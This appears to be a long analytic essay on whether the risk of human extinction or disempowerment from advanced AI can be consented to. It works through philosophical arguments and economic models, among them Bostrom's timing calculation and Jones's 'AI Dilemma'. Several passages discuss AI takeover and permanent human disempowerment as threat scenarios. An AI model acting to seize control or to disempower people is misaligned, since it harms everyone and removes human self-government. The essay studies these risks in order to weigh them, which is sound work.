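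Investors have usually agreed to less than employees have. Someone who buys shares accepts that the shares may become worthless, which is different from accepting a chance of being killed. But an investor who fully understands the risk might still want to go ahead. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. An investor can accept that 1% risk for himself, but not for anyone else. If 100,000 employees and investors accepted it, they would be one in 80,000 of the people exposed.

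### What the willingness of insiders proves

A company could concede that its staff can't consent for the public but still treat their willingness to keep working there as evidence that the risk may be reasonable, because they are well informed and their own lives are at stake.

People who join a risky venture tend to expect more from it, or fear it less, than those who stay away. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified engineers receive a job offer, and each would accept at most a 5% risk of disaster. Two hundred put the risk at 1%, 300 at 4% and 500 at 20%, so only the first two groups join. If the company surveyed its staff, it would find an average estimate of 2.8% and no one unwilling to go on, although the average among all 1,000 engineers was 11.4% and half of them refused. Later resignations would make the staff look even more confident, because the most worried people would leave first.

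Some people join AI companies because they fear the technology and want to make it safer. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. Someone who puts the risk above 10%, as Hubinger does, might stay in such a job without thinking the risk is worth running, if he expects rivals to build the technology anyway and believes he can reduce the danger from inside. His willingness then shows only that he prefers one dangerous future to another, and is little evidence of whether he would choose the danger if governments could stop everyone.

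Even a candid volunteer can consent only for himself. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI could protect humanity from other threats. His neighbour might accept only 0.01%, and neither person's figure binds the other.

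### Four ways to extend consent to the public

Perhaps the public has already consented to the risk by using AI products. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and since Coxon's resignation it has been hard to claim that nobody has heard the warnings. Customers who pay for current models help fund the next ones. Silence can also be real consent where convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient sees a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest.

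No such convention makes opening a chatbot account count as accepting a risk of extinction. Consent has a subject, a scope and a duration, according to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre. Lending someone a car for an errand, for example, doesn't authorise every journey. Similarly, a customer who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has agreed to very little, and people who have never used one face the same danger without having agreed to anything.

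Supporters of opt-out schemes, such as presumed consent to organ donation, rely on the ease of opting out. For use of an AI product to count as tacit consent to its risks, the company would have to make clear that using it meant accepting them, and give people who refused a way to escape them. The second condition can't be met for a risk of human extinction, because refusing to use the product wouldn't protect anyone.

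Hypothetical consent doesn't require actual agreement. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would presumably agree if she could. A defender of AI development might similarly argue that any reasonable person would accept the gamble if it improves everyone's prospects, as the risky vaccine did for each child in Frick's example.

But most living adults, unlike the accident victim, can answer. A surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake, because a treatment can be in her interest without her agreeing to it. If she is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, doctors should respect her refusal even when the transfusion would save her life.

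When people cannot give permission, Steel would let researchers proceed if delay does harm and the choice depends little on contested values. His example is a trial of reflective roof coatings in places where no government can speak for the residents. Few people want heat stress to continue, so the researchers can be fairly sure the residents would consent. When the choice depends heavily on values, Steel thinks real doubt about whether people would consent counts strongly against proceeding. AI seems a clear case of such doubt, since even AI researchers are evenly split between wanting faster and slower development. A developer who appeals to hypothetical consent would have to show that the gamble is good for each person by that person's own values, which is close to what Hansson's conditions already require.

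Elected governments offer a better basis for permission. Letting each person veto even small risks would bring back the paralysis problem, and Steel points out that vetoes can also conflict. If he drives somewhere, he slightly endangers a pedestrian. If he stays in his apartment, he slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If both objected, he would have no permitted option. The community therefore has to decide how people may drive and how strong floors must be, and in a democracy it does so through law. Steel concludes that researchers who follow the law of a legitimate state already have the community's permission. He would count a state as legitimate even if its democracy had many flaws, because otherwise no existing government could legitimately set taxes or traffic rules.

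An AI company that obeys the law could claim the same permission, but an American company would have it from Americans at most. Steel sees a similar problem in a French trial of an antibiotic for gay men. The trial could affect other gay men, then everyone in France who is sexually active, and nearly everyone living or yet to be born has some stake in research. He concludes that democratic states are the best decision-makers available. This is reasonable for an antibiotic trial, whose effects usually weaken with distance, but people in Nairobi face the same risk of extinction from AI as people in San Francisco.

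The law may also be silent because legislators have never considered the question. Steel would treat lawful research as permitted until the state says otherwise. That seems right for a trial that makes parking difficult, but the law's silence is a weak justification for risking every life in the country. Legislators also need reliable information from companies that may not want to be regulated. In a 2024 open letter covered by Digital Trends, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

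Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. Neither condition held when he wrote in August 2025. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking the public whether it wanted their systems. It quotes an insider who had talked of letting people elect representatives to a governance board. He reasoned that in the public's place, he would wonder why the companies got to decide what happened to him.

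A worldwide referendum would remove the problem of borders, but the people who voted no would still not have consented. Majorities routinely impose risks on people who disagree, for example by setting speed limits higher than some drivers want. If every person had a vote and 60% accepted a 1% risk of extinction, the other 40% would be 3.2 billion people, and their expected deaths would come to 32 million.

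If the vote binds them, that is because the procedure was fair and everyone needed a common rule. But such a procedure can't authorise everything. Under research rules, scientists may not force people into a painful and disabling experiment, even if it would be valuable and nobody would volunteer, and a majority vote in the village would hardly change that. A referendum on AI would need similar limits, and its supporters would have to explain why this risk falls within those limits.

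Hansson holds that informed consent requires being able to opt out, which for a large project would give each person a veto. Häggström therefore thinks that the medical idea of consent fits society-wide technologies badly. He still holds that companies need democratically legitimate collective consent. This is a claim about political authority, and such consent needs its own institutions.

### People who cannot be asked

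More than two billion of the people exposed are children. Under the 1979 US principles, another person may give permission for a child to take part in research, but should act in the child's best interest and be able to withdraw the child at any time. Researchers should normally respect the child's objections too. The commission did not resolve whether children may take part in a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers them no direct benefit. Some people thought such research should not be allowed, and others replied that a ban would rule out studies that promise great benefits to children in future.

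These rules would let a parent accept a dangerous treatment for a dying child, but they give much less support to endangering a healthy child for other people's benefit. An AI engineer's consent therefore doesn't automatically cover her own children. She would have to believe taking the risk was good for them, and she couldn't withdraw them if she changed her mind.

For people whose government doesn't represent them, Steel suggests comparing the state to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors should wait for such a patient to recover if the choice depends heavily on her values and isn't urgent, but may treat her if waiting would do harm. Residents of a dictatorship are in roughly this position. A democracy without its own AI company is more like a conscious patient in another hospital, because its people can express a view through their government but a company abroad has no duty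 to consider it.

Future generations cannot agree or refuse, and nobody has their authority to decide for them. If humanity went extinct, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong or harm anyone. Disempowerment is different because future generations might live under it for centuries.

### Giving up self-government for good

Mill also argued in *On Liberty* that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. The usual reason for leaving a person's choices alone is respect for his liberty. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so respect for it is no reason to uphold the sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the right not to become a slave as one that nobody can give away, and notes that voters delegate many decisions but can't give away their right to vote.

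One difficulty for Mill is that he would let a mountaineer climb, even though a fatal fall would also end all her future freedom. Her case differs in at least two ways from that of a man who sells himself into slavery. She only risks losing her freedom, whereas he makes the loss certain. And if she dies, nobody rules her afterwards, whereas he lives on under a master's arbitrary control and can't leave. Mill's argument therefore applies most directly to a deliberate handover of power to AI, and less clearly to someone who accepts a small risk of losing power over his own life.

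People alive today can accept a risk for themselves, but they cannot consent for future generations. Suppose everyone alive voted to give an AI system permanent control of government. Even if Mill were wrong and each voter could surrender their own freedom, their grandchildren would live under the system without having agreed to it.

Every generation binds the next through its constitutions, debts and the location of its cities, but successors can amend a constitution, refuse to pay a debt or build somewhere else. Permanent disempowerment would take away their ability to undo what they inherited. Even if a wise AI would govern people better than they govern themselves, the present generation could delegate government to it on trial and let successors end the arrangement. The present generation has no need to make the arrangement permanent, and no right to do so on its successors' behalf.

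The same limit applies to a gamble. A company that runs a 5% risk of disempowerment risks taking away something that its staff, its customers and its country's voters can't give away. It might justify the risk in some other way, such as by very large benefits to those same successors, but it can't claim consent.

### Refusing also decides for others

Halting AI development would also affect people who did not consent. A patient with a fatal disease never agreed to wait longer for a cure, and people who die in a pandemic that AI could have prevented never agreed to forgo that protection. If a healthy child may veto rapid AI development, it seems that the patient may also veto delaying it. Steel's pedestrian and neighbour were in the same deadlock, so perhaps consent can't favour either side.

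Many philosophers would reply that imposing a danger is different from failing to rescue someone. A developer who goes ahead creates a new danger for the child, while one who stops leaves the patient with a disease she would have had anyway. Medical ethics relies on a similar distinction. The 1979 commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that researchers should not injure one person, whatever the benefit to others. Likewise, a patient who needs an organ has no right to take one meant for someone ahead of her on the waiting list.

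This reply works better for a developer who chooses to stop than for a government that forces him to. A ban stops willing rescuers, which is more like restraining a lifeguard than declining to attempt a rescue oneself. Still, the police may be justified in stopping an ambulance driver from taking a shortcut through a crowd, depending on how many people he could save and how many he would endanger. So the distinction raises the standard that a risky rescue has to meet, but it doesn't rule out every such rescue. People who judge acts only by expected benefit reject the distinction and would compare the deaths on each side.

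The objection is much stronger if AI would lower the total risk of extinction, because the healthy child would then benefit too. A forum essay, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, opposes taking extinction risks but makes an exception for this case. One commenter doubted that the exception applies, because extinction from other causes seemed very unlikely in the coming decades. That opinion has no data behind it, but it points to the right comparison, since the alternative to building advanced AI now could be building it later, once researchers know better how to control it.

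People can reconsider a pause and end it, but they could not undo extinction or permanent disempowerment. A patient's death during the pause is also irreversible, so anyone who defends a pause has to weigh her life against the danger to everyone else.

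## How the answer depends on whose lives and futures count

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths. For one person with 40 years left to live, the same risk lowers life expectancy by 0.4 years, or about five months. If humanity would otherwise have ten thousand trillion descendants, the expected loss is more than 100 trillion lives. People who focus on different figures can disagree about whether to run the risk even if they agree on its probability.

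Counting deaths also means counting those that occur while AI is delayed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, postponing it for sixteen months would lead to as many deaths as the expected toll of a 1% risk of extinction. But counting deaths treats the death of a child and the death of a 95-year-old as equal losses, and it ignores that medicine can only postpone death. Bostrom therefore counts years of life instead.

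### The surgery calculation

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a high risk of dying in surgery if success would give her many more years. Everyone alive today is also going to die unless medicine changes radically. Other writers have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, which differs because a person who refuses to play is safe.

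His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only an outcome's effects on particular people, here those now alive. Let *N* be the average number of years they have left without superintelligence, *S* the average number if superintelligence goes well, and *p* the probability that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *N*, so the break-even risk is 1 − *N*/*S*.

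Bostrom sets *N* at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For *S*, he supposes new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. *S* is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would be two thirds.

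The 97% depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, at which each year counts about 3% less than the one before. If the yearly risk of death is a constant *m*, a life is worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) discounted years. This comes to about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the break-even risk falls to about 44%.

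Counting only life expectancy also implies that a person should be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Few people would accept that toss. Bostrom therefore adds versions in which extra years matter less the longer a life already is, and these favour somewhat more caution.

### How long to wait

Delaying the launch of advanced AI can also make it safer. Suppose the risk from launching today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, without discounting, the best choice is to wait about eight months and launch at a risk of about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

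In his more detailed versions, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to test. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The waits are short partly because the model overstates how many people would die in the meantime. It turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean about 208 million deaths a year, over three times the number implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The true rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age.

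In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *k*), where *a* and *b* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *k* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk (about 0.105 in this example). Lowering *a* from 2.5% to 0.75% lowers that threshold from 19% to 6% and lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years. This correction somewhat overstates the wait, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the true answer is still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

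### Why people's best bets differ

An average also hides large differences between people. The table applies the break-even formula to four illustrative cases.

| Person | Years left without AI | Break-even risk if AI adds 20 years | Break-even risk if AI allows 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child | 70 | 22% | 95% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| Elderly person | 10 | 67% | 99.3% |
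| Terminally ill patient | 1 | 95% | 99.9% |

If AI would add 20 years of life and the risk were 50%, the elderly person and the patient would gain from the gamble, but the child and the average person would lose. If it would add 1,400 years, all four should accept almost any risk.

When the launch of advanced AI can be delayed, waiting may help some people and hurt others. Suppose a five-year delay would cut the risk that the launch kills everyone from 20% to 5%. If the launch happens now, everyone has an 80% chance of surviving it. With the delay, the chance of living to see a successful launch is 94.5% for a healthy young adult whose yearly risk of death is 0.1%, but only 3% for a patient with a 50% chance of dying each year.

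Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for developing it quickly. But a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom points out that they may want it sooner so that she can benefit.

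Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would also favour a longer wait. Bostrom suspects this view reflects the poor health of old people today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The benefits might also reach only some people. If a tenth of the population received the treatment and lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years, and the break-even risk based on that average would be 77%. But the other nine tenths would gain no extra years, so by this measure they should refuse any risk.

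### Objections to the surgery comparison

Surgery normally requires the patient's consent. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the work on gradual disempowerment, objected that Bostrom's calculation omits the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a social planner. People want more than healthy years, such as happy children and a world that continues after them. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analyzing the trade-offs can help whoever ought to decide.

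That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it means that a favourable result doesn't give anyone permission to operate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also thinks, though he gives no data, that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for a life of 1,000 years, and that they would refuse even a 1% risk.

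Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* could also be the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the simple calculation would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy would increase at any risk up to that level. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are plausible, but they rely on moral considerations that the calculation leaves out.

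Others objected that the choice between superintelligence and dying at the usual age is false, because ordinary medicine or narrower AI systems might also extend life. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting longer to develop superintelligence. He models the effects of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to cite it more loosely, as a general case for acceleration. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, did put the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" in his newsletter *Import AI 445*, though he also mentioned the case for slowing down at the very end.

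### Counting future generations

Bostrom's results change considerably if people today care even moderately about future generations. A commenter in the same discussion reran the simplest model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008.

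On the impersonal view, the lives of people who would otherwise never exist count in their own right. Suppose humanity could last a billion years, with each year about as valuable as the next. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save ten million years of that future on average, so it would be worth a delay of almost ten million years. If humanity could last only 100,000 years, the same reduction would still be worth a delay of about 1,000 years. Bostrom argued along these lines in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He now summarises the paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

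Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential as well as the lives of people at the time, so humanity should make itself safe before it pursues more ambitious goals. A century spent on safety would be a small part of a future that could last millions of years.

The impersonal view can also lead to extreme conclusions. Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim, in a 2013 paper, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This requires a future of at least 10^16 lives (a hundred million divided by 0.00000001). A ten-year delay that cost 620 million lives would then be justified if it lowered the risk by just over six millionths of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI anywhere near that precisely. Häggström wrote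 in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking such claims literally. He has now repeated the warning about Bostrom's 2026 paper, although that paper points in the opposite direction.

The main dispute is whether extinction is bad for reasons beyond what it does to the people who die. One commenter imagined everyone becoming infertile but living out their lives happily. He expected almost any politician to call this a catastrophe, although nobody would die sooner. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on managing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on amenities for the current population. Both observations can be true, because a government may care about the future without giving people who don't yet exist the same weight as its own citizens. Even modest concern for the future favours a longer wait than Bostrom's calculation does.

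### Arguments against a long delay

The case for delay is weaker if humanity could go extinct from some other cause while it waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this ongoing risk with the one-time risk of introducing superintelligence, which Ord calls a transition risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile once another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by less than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. If other causes carry a 0.1% risk each year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, that point comes when the AI risk is about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should accept even more risk, since they may die of ordinary causes before a safer launch.

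*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues against this kind of gamble because people who accept a risk of extinction whenever the benefits look large enough will keep accepting such risks until one ends in disaster. A commenter replied that AI might differ from other gambles because success could make humanity safe enough to stop taking them. That would be a strong reason to take one risk, but only if the developer could show that a working superintelligence would bring lasting safety rather than a further series of dangerous systems.

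A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but always wants one more minute. Even if no individual keeps putting off the decision, power may always belong to people healthy enough to prefer waiting, and a strict global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 2%, but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If a future without superintelligence were worth nothing, the expected value of pausing would be 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%, of the value of a good future with superintelligence, compared with 90% for going ahead. If a future without superintelligence were worth half as much as a good one with it, pausing would be better, at 93%.

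On some impersonal views, human extinction would not end everything of value if AI systems with worthwhile lives replaced humanity. Häggström calls people who favour such a replacement successionists, and notes that Bostrom isn't one. If there were a 50% chance that AI successors would live lives as valuable as those of future humans, the expected loss from extinction would be about half as large on these views. But nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences, or whether anything they valued would be worth having. A 1% risk of extinction would also still mean 83 million expected deaths, however valuable the successors' lives were.

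### Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter

Häggström uses the 2% "Faust parameter" as a limit on the risk of letting AI development continue. Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* defines it more narrowly, as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it "might be as high as 0.02".

If Aaronson weighs outcomes by their probability, a break-even risk of 2% means he considers the catastrophe 49 times as bad as getting answers to the great questions is good. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 2% risk would mean 166 million expected deaths. Someone who cared less about those questions, or more about future generations, would choose a lower figure.

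Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. When asked for such an estimate, he also gave about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and so favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". The two figures only happen to match. If he later raised his estimate to 10%, his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept in exchange for those answers, could stay at 2%, and he would then have a reason to oppose a project that offered only those answers.

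Aaronson wrote that he didn't yet know whose side he would be on in a possible conflict between people and a superintelligent "alien", and that he would at least like to hear the alien's side. Someone who counts only human lives would side with people without hesitation, which shows how much the answer depends on whose interests count.

### How bad disempowerment is compared with extinction

People who have permanently lost control of their future have lost something important even if they are healthy. It therefore can't be right to count only expected deaths, because that gives disempowerment no weight if nobody dies.

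Counting years of life can make even permanent AI control a gain for people now alive. Suppose an AI system took permanent control but kept everyone alive for 1,400 years. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive would gain as long as each year was more than 40/1,400, or about 3%, as good as a year of life today. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life could assign those years a much lower value, but the formula doesn't determine what that value should be.

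Bostrom's formula also assumes that the quality of life after a launch is positive. A commenter objected that this leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude under an AI system or the few people who control one. A longer life would make such an outcome worse. If lasting servitude were as bad as a good outcome is good, and the two were equally likely, they would cancel out, and people would be better off with 40 years of ordinary life. Another commenter replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did everything better than people. The first answered that powerful people may want to dominate others even if it earns them nothing. The history of slavery and absolute monarchy makes this plausible but doesn't show how likely lasting servitude is.

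On the impersonal view, how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction depends on how much of the future's value would survive. Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, because both would destroy humanity's long-term potential. If a permanently disempowered humanity would achieve a fifth of what a free one could, disempowerment would be 80% as bad as extinction. Disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI system governed well and people flourished, and far worse if the system caused large-scale suffering for millions of years.

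This makes it hard to interpret estimates that combine the two outcomes, such as the median estimate of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If the whole 5% were the risk of extinction, expected deaths would be 415 million. If half of it were the risk of disempowerment in which nobody died, expected deaths would fall to about 208 million, but the loss to future generations might be almost as large.

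## Economic models of the highest risk worth taking

Counting years of life leaves out how well people live during them. Advanced AI might make people much richer as well as healthier, and several economists have calculated how much extinction risk that wealth could justify. They imagine a social planner who adds up everyone's well-being, weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The highest extinction risk the planner would accept ranges from 0.001% to more than 90% in these models. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much people gain by getting richer and how highly they value being alive.

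### The value of a year of life

US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life and derive it from the trade-offs people make over small risks to themselves. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones converts this into a value for each year of life. A 40-year-old American may have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

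No worker in such data chose a one-in-three chance of death, let alone a chance of extinction. To apply the figure to large risks, Jones has to add assumptions about how well-being rises with consumption.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as it runs, and each year of use has a 1% chance of killing everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, growth stops and people keep the living standard they have reached.

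Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% in every later year, but it also creates a 1% chance of losing all those years. Each year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption for every later year. The gain is larger, so the planner keeps running the AI. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and they would give up more dollars for another year of life. The expected loss therefore grows relative to the gain, and the planner stops when it equals the gain.

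Let *u*(*c*) be a person's well-being at consumption *c*, *u*′(*c*) the well-being from one more dollar, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk of extinction. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*). Another year of AI lowers expected well-being by *δu*(*c*) and raises it by *gcu*′(*c*), and these are equal when *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they multiply both sides equally. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

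How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. At a value of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when that factor is *e*^4, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and humanity's chance of surviving that long is *e*^(−0.4), or 67%. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, Jones notes that US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

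If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never start the AI. The cutoff is a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones calls both the 1% and the 2% "completely made up", and nobody could measure the difference between them today, yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to zero.

### Why higher risk aversion changes the answer

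At a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the doubling before it. With today's consumption set to 1, well-being at consumption *c* in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*. It equals 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Economists call this kind of utility bounded, unlike logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling.

With bounded utility, the planner stops taking the risk much sooner. The table shows what Jones's rule gives for a 1% yearly risk, and its last column applies the rule to an AI that is ten times safer.

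| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Total risk if the AI is ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 61% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 1.4% |

Under logarithmic utility, making the AI safer almost doubles the total risk the planner takes, because the planner would then run it for 940 years. This plan is unrealistic, since no economy could grow by 10% a year for that long, but it shows how strongly logarithmic utility favours getting richer over staying alive. A more risk-averse planner also runs a safer AI for longer, but takes less total risk.

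The results also depend on the value assigned to a statistical life. In later work, Jones finds that with logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, raising this value from $5 million to $15 million lowers the acceptable total risk from about 50% to about 10%.

### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, which is closer to the choice people usually have in mind, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and the whole extinction risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme version of what some economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

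| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to 7. That would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%, if living standards otherwise stayed where they are. But ordinary growth would close much of that gap, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%. At a risk aversion of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and so prefers higher values of risk aversion.

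Longer lives have a much larger effect because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate lowers the model's discount rate from 2% to 1.5% a year. This makes the future worth a third more, which would justify a 25% risk even if AI brought no growth. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation gives high break-even risks for a similar reason.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the break-even risk. Jones lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost fully, and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the break-even risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7% to 3%. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 91%. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones argues that this faster growth isn't essential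 and gives an example in which the number of births each year stays the same and everyone lives twice as long. However, the break-even risk in that example is 50%.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by the pseudonymous harsimony (2024), tests how much the treatment of population matters if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If twice as many people count as twice as good, the acceptable risk is 52%. If each additional person adds less value than the last, it is 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly that value declines. The post is informal, but the range of results illustrates why a planner who counts future people must also decide how much a larger population is worth.

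### Why rich and poor would choose differently

In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so poor people would accept more risk from the same AI than rich people would. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, while rich people already live well and mostly want more years to enjoy.

How much richer and poorer people disagree depends on risk aversion. If risk aversion is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the US average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI brought each of them 10% growth, the poorer person would want to start it at any yearly risk below 4%, and the richer person only below 0.8%. With logarithmic utility, the two limits would be much closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%. Jones's figure of six years is for the average American, so by the same reasoning a planner who represented the whole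 world, which is poorer on average, should accept more risk.

Poor people's limit is higher because they lack things that money could buy, not because their lives matter less. A transfer of income could provide many of those things without endangering anyone, and they would gain from the gamble only if the growth reached them. At a risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption is worth four times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one, so the case for running the risk is weakest when the gains go to people who are already rich.

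### A much stricter result, and where it comes from

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) reach far lower limits at most levels of risk aversion. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and they assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year as long as people make the important decisions. In their model, much faster growth requires an AI takeover because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, and everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals turn out to conflict with human survival.

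The second column of the table gives the highest chance of immediate extinction that the paper's planner would tolerate, assuming 30% growth after a takeover and a 3% discount rate. One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table gives 0.28%. The last two columns follow from the paper's formulas.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six |
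|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner regard a risk aversion of 1.5 as realistic, so they take 0.28% as their main result. But this figure depends heavily on their assumption that life at bare subsistence is no better than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so if consumption today is $47,000 a year, a person could subsist on one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth 430 years of consumption, about 70 times the value Jones takes from US data.

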